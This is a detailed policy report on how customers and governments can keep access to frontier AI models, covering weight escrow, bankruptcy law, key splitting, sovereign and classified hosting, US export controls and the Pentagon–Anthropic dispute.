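Developers have the strongest reason to insist on the safety filters, because Fable 5 without these classifiers would in effect be Mythos 5. Once the model is on the customer's machines, the developer has to rely on the contract and inspections to keep the filters in place.

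Somebody then has to show that the deposit works. Virginia IT Agency's *Source code escrow*, part of the state's purchasing manual, lists six basic checks. They start with cataloguing the files and confirming that they are readable, and end with building the program from the deposit, testing it and confirming that it is usable once installed. For a model, the equivalent is for engineers who don't work for the developer to start the model from the deposit on machines with no connection to the developer. They should run a fixed set of test prompts and compare the scores with those of the live service, rather than the exact wording of the answers, because small differences in rounding between machines can change an answer.

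A full test creates a risk because it puts decrypted weights on a running server. An escrow agent that carries out the test becomes a host while it lasts. The PRA's *SS2/21*, the British statement that asks banks to consider escrow, tells them to manage the risks that testing creates, such as data theft.

One compromise is to test at the developer's site while the agent's engineers watch. The developer then encrypts the tested files in front of them, and the agent records a hash of the encrypted package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The agent can check the hash every month without being able to read the weights. However, the test only shows that the deposit worked on the developer's machines, and the customer's may differ. A customer that expects to rely on the deposit should rehearse on its own hardware at least once, perhaps with a smaller model that uses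 the same serving code.

Meeker also says that developers often fail to update their deposits, so the agent may hold a different version from the one the customer uses. This is likely with models because they change quickly. GitHub's Copilot dropped Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months after it had been Anthropic's best released model, so an annual schedule could miss a version's whole useful life. The weights need replacing only when the customer moves to a new version, but the filters and serving code change more often and are much smaller, so it makes sense to update those monthly. It also makes sense to require the agent to destroy old weights once a new deposit has passed its test.

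### Deciding when the agent must release

The parties to an escrow agreement fight over the release conditions. Almost every agreement includes liquidation, in which the developer closes and a trustee sells its assets, and Meeker says this condition is seldom controversial. Developers resist three other common conditions. They argue that a company reorganising under bankruptcy protection will probably keep serving customers, that a breach of vague maintenance duties is too easy to allege, and that release after a takeover would scare off buyers. The takeover argument is particularly strong for a frontier model, since the service is most likely to survive if someone buys the developer.

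Loosely worded conditions can let an ordinary dispute trigger a release. Virginia's manual lists "failure to perform any obligation under the agreement" as a possible condition. Read literally, that would entitle a state agency to the supplier's source code if a report were late. Raymond, a former contracts specialist at an escrow company, says that customers often see escrow as leverage over developers whose support disappoints them. If a court later finds that a release of frontier weights was wrongful, it can award money but can't undo the release.

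A safer condition would refer to the loss the customer fears. For example, the agent might release the weights if the developer has not served the named version, or an agreed successor, for 15 consecutive days after written notice. The agent can check this without judging who is at fault. The clause needs an exception for customers the developer has suspended for misuse. Otherwise, a customer that lost its account for building malware could claim the service had stopped and collect the weights.

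When a customer requests release, the agent normally tells the developer and gives it some days to object. Contreras points out that escrow agents avoid risk, and that under the usual terms any objection from the developer will block release until a court orders it. A hostile developer, or the trustee of a bankrupt one, can therefore stop the process with a letter. Customers usually ask for fast arbitration instead. A realistic timetable is still slow, as these illustrative figures show:

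15 days of outage + 10 days to object + 30 days of arbitration + 14 days to install = 69 days

The June 2026 cut-off lasted 18 days, so the customer would have had the official service back seven weeks before its emergency copy was ready. Escrow suits a loss that lasts many months, and the customer still needs a tested substitute in the meantime.

The licence has to match the purpose too. Meeker's sample clause lets the customer use released source code only for "maintaining and correcting errors". A customer bound by that wording could receive a model's weights without a clear right to run them for its daily work.

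### Insolvency law

Bankruptcy is a standard reason for wanting escrow, but it is one of the hardest events to cover in a contract under American law. When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops others from taking its property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's guide *Three Steps Licensees Can Take to Protect Their IP Rights in Bankruptcy* advises customers to presume that the stay applies and to ask the court for relief from it. A customer that knowingly violates the stay may have to pay damages.

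Customers could once lose their licences when the licensor went bankrupt. In 1985, an appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel its contract with Lubrizol, which had paid for the right to use a metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets customers keep their rights by continuing to pay royalties if the bankruptcy trustee rejects the licence. The section also bars the trustee from interfering with a customer's right to obtain the licensed property "from another entity", which would include an escrow agent.

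This protection covers rights under the licence and any agreement "supplementary" to it. Virginia IT Agency's *Bankruptcy of supplier* therefore recommends using that exact term in the escrow agreement, and Eric Goldman's *Drafting Exercises* includes a clause that does so. The customer keeps the property as it stood when the bankruptcy case began. Under the text reproduced in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), the customer generally can't force the bankrupt company to perform its other duties, so it shouldn't expect updates or technical help.

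Section 365(n) protects licensees of intellectual property, but a customer who pays for a model's answers over the internet may have no licence to its weights. The contract should grant that licence at signing and forbid the customer to use it until the weights are released from escrow. Meeker recommends the same wording for ordinary software because courts are reluctant to force a company to grant a licence it only promised.

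A clause that releases the weights when the developer becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy may also be void, because section 365(e) stops parties from changing a contract solely for either reason. A 1992 model agreement from an American Bar Association committee nevertheless used both events as triggers. Raymond thinks Congress probably wanted customers to get the escrowed material, but finds no clear rule that section 365(n) overrides section 365(e). The safer triggers are the trustee's rejection of the licence and a material breach by the developer, such as a long outage.

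Even a well-drafted condition may not produce a quick release. Westermeier and Warden (2010) write that collecting escrowed material "may be an exception" to the automatic stay. Given that uncertainty, a cautious agent will probably wait for the judge to rule before handing over a bankrupt company's most valuable asset. The protection also comes from American law, and Cooley has asked whether it works in cross-border bankruptcies. That matters to a customer whose developer is based in France or China.

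A customer that already has a working copy is in a stronger position if the developer goes bankrupt. After the software company Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in 1985, the US Justice Department kept using its case-tracking program and installed it in 23 more prosecutors' offices. An appeals court held in 1991 that this did not violate the bankruptcy stay, which is meant to prevent a scramble for the debtor's assets. The department already had its copies and claimed a right to use them, and the court left the contract dispute to be decided elsewhere. The case suggests that a developer's bankruptcy would disrupt on-premises hosting less than escrow, but on-premises hosting requires an extra running copy from the first day.

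### Chips and export licences

A customer can win the release and still be unable to run the files it receives, because the machines that used to run them belong to the developer or a cloud company. Computing power is scarce enough that even buyers of whole AI companies worry about it. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) calls it a "threshold question" whether a target's contracts for computing power survive the sale. An escrow customer gets no such contracts, so it needs its own reserved chips. These must be the kind the deposit was built for, because serving code written for Google's chips won't run on Nvidia's.

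Foreign customers may also need an export licence when the weights are released. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The rules are still unsettled, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as uncertain whether the new American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The escrow agreement should at least state who applies for the licence and what happens to the deposit if the government refuses.

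### Encrypting the deposit and splitting the key

If the developer encrypts the deposit and someone other than the escrow agent keeps the key, a thief has to steal both the deposit and the key. But if there is only one key and its holder loses it, the deposit becomes useless.

The usual remedy is to split the key so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. Suppose that the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at position zero, such as 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each holder the value at one position:

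12, 21, 34, 51, 72

The holders of the first three shares can work backwards to the secret. The gaps between their numbers are 9 and 13. The gaps grow by 4 at each step, so the previous gap must be 5, and the secret is 12 − 5 = 7. Two holders can't do this because many curves pass through their two points. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that gives two holders no information about the secret.

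The benefit can be estimated with some illustrative figures. Suppose that a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing any one share, that each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, and that all these events are independent. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that a thief gets at least three shares in a year is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008 = 0.008%

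Recovery fails if at least three holders are unavailable:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012 = 0.12%

Changing the number of shares needed trades one risk for the other.

| Arrangement | Thief gets the key within a year | Key can't be rebuilt when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 2% | 5% |
| Any two of five | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |
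| Any four of five | 0.00008% | 2.3% |

The excellent figures for three of five, on both counts, depend heavily on holders failing independently, and their failures are often linked. All five might keep their shares in the same brand of security device, or be subject to the same court. A 0.5% chance each year that one flaw exposes every share would raise the total annual risk of theft to about 0.5%, more than sixty times the figure in the table. A single bankruptcy judge could also order five American holders to do nothing.

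*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for identifying the owners of AI agents in China, notes that splitting a secret can fail if too few holders are available, and that the holders' independence is "institutional, not mathematical" if the state appoints them all. For model weights, the five holders might be the developer, the customer, the escrow agent, a law firm in another country and a regulator. Neither the developer nor the customer could then release or block the key alone.

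A thief can also accumulate shares over several years if nobody replaces them. At the same 2% a year, a thief has a 9.6% chance of getting any given share within five years and about a 0.76% chance of collecting three, nearly a hundred times the one-year figure. The developer can prevent this by issuing new shares every year and having the holders destroy the old ones. New shares come from a different random curve, so a thief can't combine them with old ones.

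Splitting the key protects the weights only until the key is reassembled. Once three holders combine their shares and the customer decrypts the weights, the customer has an ordinary copy, which it can duplicate and a thief can steal. (Some designs release the key only to hardware that proves what software it is running.) The developer should therefore inspect the customer's site before signing the escrow agreement and regularly afterwards, since nobody will have time to secure a data centre during the emergency that triggers the release.

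## Hosting a model on a customer's premises or in another country

A hosted copy runs every day, whereas an escrow copy stays encrypted until something goes wrong. The customer therefore doesn't have to fight over the release of the weights or rush to install them, but machines near the customer hold usable weights from the start.

Suppliers sell many such arrangements as "sovereign", but the label covers very different levels of control. A ministry's model may run inside the country while a company in Seattle can switch it off in a minute, or it may run in the ministry's own basement, where no outsider can reach it. A buyer has to ask who can log in to the machines, who holds the keys, who can stop the service, and whether the model keeps running when the site is cut off.

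### From a rented region to a licensed file

The table orders the arrangements by how much control leaves the developer. It describes typical terms, and individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who can log in as administrator | Who holds the keys to the weights | Who can stop the service | Does it run when cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local region of the developer's usual cloud | Engineers of the developer and the cloud company | Developer and cloud company | Either company, remotely | Usually not |
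| Cloud run by a national partner | The partner's staff, with supervised help from the supplier | Depends on the contract | The partner at once; the supplier slowly, by withholding updates | For a time, if the partner has planned for it |
| Sealed appliance run by the vendor | The vendor's staff or its contractor's | Vendor | Vendor; the customer can only pull the plug | Only if nothing in it needs to contact the vendor |
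| Disconnected installation run by the customer | The customer's staff | Customer, unless the hardware keeps them from it | Customer; the vendor only by letting a licence lapse | Yes |
| Weights licensed outright | Anyone the customer chooses | Customer | Customer; the vendor only through a court | Yes |

Cloud companies advertise encryption keys that the customer holds, which can confuse buyers. These keys normally encrypt the customer's own documents. By withdrawing a key, the customer can stop the cloud company from reading its stored files, but it can't use the key to unlock the weights or keep the model running.

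In a local region, the usual cloud company serves the model from a data centre near the customer. This can keep prompts inside the country, but it does not protect against an order to the developer, as Amazon's Stockholm region showed in June. Since January 2026, Amazon has also run a separate European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg, which EU residents operate through European companies that Amazon owns. Amazon says this cloud can keep running without a connection to the rest of the world, and has promised the cloud's staff a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it. These are serious preparations for a cut cable, but nobody has tested whether the European managers would defy an order to their American parent.

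OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, helps governments build data centres in their own countries. Its best-known project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, includes a photograph of a scale model of the site, taken in November 2025 while the real one was under construction. Because American companies would operate the site, it belongs next to an ordinary cloud region in the table. The Emirates would gain computing power, but the announced plan does not give them a copy of the weights under their own control.

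Under a national-partner arrangement, a local company employs the administrators and licenses the cloud software from an American supplier. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's software in France and inspects Google's updates before installing them. In December 2025, it obtained SecNumCloud, a French security qualification that requires protection against non-European laws. Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany run Microsoft's software under the same arrangement. OpenAI and the software company SAP, which owns Delos Cloud, chose Delos Cloud to host OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service that they announced in September 2025 and planned to start in 2026.

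A partner can keep its machines running when the American supplier would have to shut them down, but it can't make the supplier send more security fixes. A buyer should also ask where the model runs, because software in a partner's data centre may only pass prompts to a model somewhere else. In that case, the national cloud protects the rest of the system but not the model.

With a sealed appliance, the vendor delivers servers with the model already loaded and remains their administrator. Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud is the leading example. In August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, and offered a preview on a connected version. Singapore government agencies were among the first customers it named. Google or a partner can operate the machines. The more of that work the customer's staff take over, the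 closer the arrangement comes to a customer-run installation.

Google can't send a stop command to an air-gapped appliance. The appliance may still stop by itself, because software often depends on licences and digital certificates that expire. The contract should list everything that expires and specify who may renew it during a dispute.

Microsoft offers a form of on-premises hosting that the customer's administrators run entirely, with no access for Microsoft's engineers. In February 2026, it announced that Azure Local, which puts its cloud software on a customer's own servers, could run fully disconnected. It also announced support for large models on such sites through Foundry Local. But Foundry Local was built around open-weight models, including OpenAI's small gpt-oss, and not the flagship GPT models that Microsoft serves online and that a customer could easily expect.

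France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere go furthest and license weights for the customer to run. Mistral gives many models away and sells the right to self-host others, such as Mistral Medium 3, which it released in May 2025 and said could run on as few as four chips. Cohere's Command A, also from 2025, has 111 billion weights:

111,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 111 gigabytes

Command A fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the trillion-weight example earlier needed eight bigger ones. Cohere lets researchers download the model for non-commercial use, so commercial customers are paying for permission and support. It also means that anyone who stole the weights from a customer's site would get a file that is already available online.

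As control passes to the customer, the model on offer usually gets weaker. A local region can carry the newest Claude or GPT, while the licensed files are smaller models or open ones, well behind the frontier by December 2026. A developer that can't log in can't see misuse or theft, so it has good reason to send only weights it can afford to lose. Gemini is the main commercial exception. Google relies partly on hardware that is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to the people who administer the machine. (Developers have also installed frontier models on American classified networks, where the customer is their own government.)

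### American export rules on weights

The developer of an American model must also be legally allowed to send the weights abroad. The Commerce Department has long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer that installs weights in Abu Dhabi has therefore exported them, but one that answers prompts from Emirati users on servers in Virginia traditionally has not.

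The first general control on weights came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category, 4E091, for the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting them anywhere would require a licence, and the Commerce Department would refuse applications by default (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025).

A common estimate shows which models this would have caught. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with a trillion weights, all in use at once, trained on 20 trillion fragments would need:

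6 × 10¹² weights × 2 × 10¹³ fragments = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is just over the threshold. A model the size of Command A, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The rule was therefore aimed at frontier models and would not have covered most of the model weights licensed today.

It also had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that it exempted open weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open ones. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could use an exception to export to anywhere not under an American arms embargo. The most advanced American weights could be stored abroad only under strict security conditions. The list of favoured countries that National Law Review published includes Germany, Japan and Britain, but not Austria, which invited Anthropic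 to Europe in June 2026.

Sources disagree about whether this rule still exists, mostly because they were written at different times. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. The department said in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. Many summaries from that month prematurely call the rule rescinded.

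The department sent a draft rule on the subject for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing it. The law firm Pillsbury repeated this to its clients, which was correct at the time.

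On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule. (The bureau runs the Commerce Department's export controls.) A law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that this removes category 4E091. As of December 2026, a developer doesn't need an American licence to send closed weights abroad merely because of the computing power used to train them. The ordinary controls on embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and military uses still apply. The bureau is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could amend it.

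The rescission also removed the security conditions on weights stored abroad. How well a foreign ministry guards a copy of an American frontier model now depends mostly on the developer's own policy and its contract with the ministry.

The bureau dropped its control on weights but tightened its controls on the chips that run them. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements. This exemption favours the arrangements that leave the most control with Americans. Microsoft can use it to equip its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean ministry that wants to run a model on its own new servers needs one. An appliance that Google owns and operates at the ministry might qualify for the exemption,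 but a buyer should get legal advice on this before signing.

A second chip control matters to sovereign data centres that rent out spare capacity. The bureau now requires a licence for chips that will go into any data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 on this scale:

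12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is equivalent to only 95 eight-chip servers, so a national computing centre that sells time to a Chinese company could pass it quickly. Centres that already had such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Commerce Department can still restrict one developer's models by letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It was refusing to enforce the diffusion rule when it sent that letter, so the end of the rule does not prevent another such letter. The June letter also covered transfers within a country, so an Austrian company with a copy in Vienna would have needed a licence to pass it to another company in the same city.

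### The executive orders, the accord and the unpublished framework

In autumn 2026 the White House announced several measures on AI, none of which explicitly addresses foreign hosting. The executive order of 29 September replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. For now, the main effect on customers is that a search for "AI" will miss new American rules such as the November chip rule, which uses "SI" throughout. The definition could matter more if later export controls adopt it.

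Six AI companies also signed an accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it creates no legally binding rules. None of the reported commitments specifies where a company may keep its weights, although a competent auditor would want a list of every site that holds them.

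The framework for testing new models before release is more likely to affect hosting. It stems from the June executive order, under which it is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by Fortune (2026). The White House showed the framework to invited companies in August but didn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During a 30-day government review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

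A developer that followed those terms probably could not install the same model at a foreign ministry during the 30 days. It is unclear what happens afterwards. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might count as "trusted partners" with early access, and in October Conner still listed sharing with them as an open question. A foreign customer that wants new versions on the day of release should therefore expect to get them late, and should ask the developer to state in the contract what the framework allows.

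The framework is voluntary, but Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has tools for those who skip the process. This suggests that a developer would take a risk by ignoring it.

### Whether a local copy makes a country sovereign

Supporters of local hosting rarely promise complete independence. Chatham House's paper accepts that smaller countries can't avoid depending on American and Chinese technology, but argues that they can still gain more control over how they deploy AI. It recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance wrote with the Carnegie Endowment after a workshop in June 2026, suggests "AI agency" as a more practical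 term, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that suit its interests.

The objection is that hosting a model in the right country changes little. The chips come from Nvidia, the updates come from the developer, and American law still applies to both abroad. So, the argument goes, the US government has many ways to stop the service.

Those forms of dependence take effect at very different speeds, and legal control is the fastest. Anthropic switched off its models on the evening the June directive arrived, and any local service whose administrators work for an American company could stop as quickly. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He was talking about data, but an order to stop a model would go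 through the same chain of command.

The lack of updates takes months to cause harm. A disconnected model keeps giving the same answers, but meanwhile attackers find flaws in the software around it and competitors move to better models.

Chips are slower still, because a chip already in the rack doesn't need its maker's permission to work. Suppose that a site has 100 servers with eight chips each, that 6% of the chips fail each year, and that the country can't buy replacements. After three years it would have:

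800 × 0.94³ ≈ 664 chips

If engineers can move working chips between machines, 83 servers are still running. The 6% figure is illustrative, and a site that stocks spares would do better. A country in this position can't expand its computing capacity, and its machines are getting old, but its tax office can still operate.

The objection is therefore decisive against a local region run by the developer's usual cloud company, but much weaker against a disconnected site operated by local staff, which can keep running for months or years after a cutoff. That time also has political value, because a government whose essential systems can run alone for a year doesn't have to make concessions in the first week of a dispute. The Stanford memo describes sovereignty as a possible deterrent to being cut off, and notes that other leverage, such as control of critical minerals, may work only once before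 the other side finds another supplier.

European models also change the legal argument. The diffusion rule would have extended American control to some closed weights produced abroad with American chips. That claim appears to have lapsed with the removal of category 4E091, so a French ministry that licenses weights from Mistral no longer has to worry about it. But Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept the worldwide reach of its rule on advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

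Staffing is a more practical weakness. According to the Stanford memo, many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. A ministry that takes over the administrator's role needs people who can patch the servers, replace failed parts and detect intruders at any hour. If it hires the vendor's engineers to do this, the arrangement is closer to a sealed appliance than to the disconnected installation it paid for.

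Countries also differ in what they need to run. The memo describes the line between uses that need frontier AI and those for which "good enough" AI will do as critical and often unresolved. A tax office can sort letters with a licensed or open model on its own premises. A national cyber defence centre may have good reason to need a frontier model, and for such cases the memo suggests that the United States could assure access in return for safety and security commitments. It also reports that few countries currently regard American assurances as credible. A government that wants frontier weights on its own soil would need to offer something in return, and the most useful offer is probably a site that the developer can inspect and has reason to trust.

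Before accepting any of these systems, the buyer can test the supplier's claims. The buyer's engineers should cut every outside connection, suspend the supplier's logins and run the model on its normal work for a week. They should also set the clock forward a year on a spare server to find licences and certificates that would expire. The contract should list whatever stops working and set a deadline for the supplier to fix it.

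## Installing a model on a classified network

The United States government already runs closed frontier models on its classified networks, on machines that the developers can't reach. Many foreign ministries also want to host models out of the developers' reach. Much about the American installations is secret, but the public record covers the one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory fairly well. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has also produced sworn evidence about what a developer can and can't do once its model is on a classified network.

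### Impact Levels 5, 6 and 7

The Pentagon gives each cloud service an Impact Level, a number that shows how sensitive the government information on it may be. Frontier models run on services at the top three levels.

| Level | Information allowed | Typical conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Machines kept apart from ordinary commercial customers | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform |
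| 6 | Up to Secret | Separate machines off the internet; administrators with security clearances | Amazon's Secret cloud |
| 7 | Top Secret and above | Stricter buildings, clearances and access lists | Amazon's Top Secret cloud |

The Pentagon's public guide to cloud security stops at Level 6. Officials and companies use "Impact Level 7" informally for anything higher.

Level 5 is unclassified but easy to mistake for a classified level. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* says new tools for Levels 6 and 7 would be available through GenAI.mil. But Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* describes GenAI.mil as unclassified. A company that announces its model is "on GenAI.mil" hasn't necessarily put any weights on a classified network.

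The levels also rate how well a site protects the government's information. Guards, clearances and the lack of an internet connection protect the developer's weights too, but only as a side effect. The official who accredits a site wants to know whether a spy could read Secret files there, and has no particular reason to count copies of the weights or limit how fast an administrator can duplicate them inside the network. Level 6 accreditation doesn't correspond to any of RAND's security levels, so a developer that wants those controls has to ask for them in the contract.

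### Getting the weights in

The government can test a model before accepting it, as Anthropic pointed out in a court filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic*. Testers can do much of this without the weights, by sending prompts to the developer's ordinary service. They have to wait until the model is on the classified network to run any test that uses secret material.

Somebody then has to get the file across the gap. A cleared courier can carry it in on a drive. The alternative is a data diode, a link that physically works in one direction only: the outside end of an optical fibre has a light source, and the inside end has only a detector, so nothing inside can send data back. At one gigabit a second, a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours:

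8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

The receiving machine can't have lost data resent, so the sender includes redundant data, and staff compare the file's hash on both sides. They also scan the file for malicious code. One common format for weights can contain programs as well as numbers, so a careful host will insist on a format that excludes executable code.

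Anything brought onto a classified network usually stays there. A drive that has been connected to a Secret machine is treated as Secret, and so are the model's prompts, answers and error logs. This makes the weights harder to steal, but it also deprives the developer of the records it would normally use to spot misuse or diagnose a fault.

Cleared staff install the model, and their employer depends on who hosts it. Amazon hosts Claude in its classified clouds, and military users have reached it through the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the data company Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the armed forces, and describes the military as "by and large renting access" to commercial AI. A model on a classified network can therefore run on machines that a contractor owns and administers, in which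 case the government's continued access depends on that contractor as well as on the developer.

Updates go through the same process. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court in March 2026 that the company could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

### Los Alamos

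In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft on the deployment. OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

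On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the supercomputer.

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), OpenAI brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in May 2025 in several locked metal briefcases, with armed security. The journalist Joshua Keating wrote the article after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, and he names no witness to the delivery. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor the parallel one from NNSA (2025), the agency that oversees the three laboratories, mentions the delivery. The popular story is plausible, since the file would fit on ordinary drives and Keating interviewed the people who run the machine, but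 it rests on one article.

The dates don't quite match either. The laboratory said in August that Venado had moved to the classified network "earlier this year", while Keating dates the move to August. On Keating's account, the weights spent about three months on a machine that researchers were still using for general science.

Sharing one installation is a good way to limit copies. Three laboratories got the model, but only one site had to guard the weights. According to Vox, users type prompts at their desktop computers much as the public does with ChatGPT, so they can use the model without having the weights file. Los Alamos alone has about 18,000 employees, but only the administrators of Venado, presumably a far smaller group, could copy the weights.

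The laboratory also has plenty of computing power, which many customers who ask for a copy lack. Venado has 2,560 chips suited to running AI models. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, but the trillion-weight example from earlier gives a sense of scale, assuming 96 gigabytes of fast memory per chip, which is usual for this type:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes per chip ≈ 10.4, so 11 chips

That is less than 0.5% of Venado. Los Alamos could run dozens of instances and still have most of the machine free for simulations.

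o3 had been public for about a month when the weights arrived in May 2025. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time of the August announcement, which called o3 the company's "latest" reasoning model.

The staff came to rely on it anyway, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The move to the secure network also cut off several unclassified research projects. This is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. If each gets its own model, Los Alamos will have to guard weights on three machines across networks with different rules.

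### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the department signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the contract paperwork through a lawsuit and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks.

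Anthropic says its contracts never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, every AI contract permit "any lawful use". His memo also told the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications (Tillipman, 2026). In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, reads this as covering refusals built into a model as well as limits written into its contract.

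Anthropic wouldn't drop its two exceptions. On 26 February its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Pentagon had threatened to remove the company from its systems, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to force the removal of the safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential. He offered to keep the models available for as long as a handover to another provider took.

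The next day Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, which excludes a supplier on the grounds that its products could endanger government systems. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In August she found the designation before her unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's file of reasons as "slim".

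The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The decision left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Defence contractors could still use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon.

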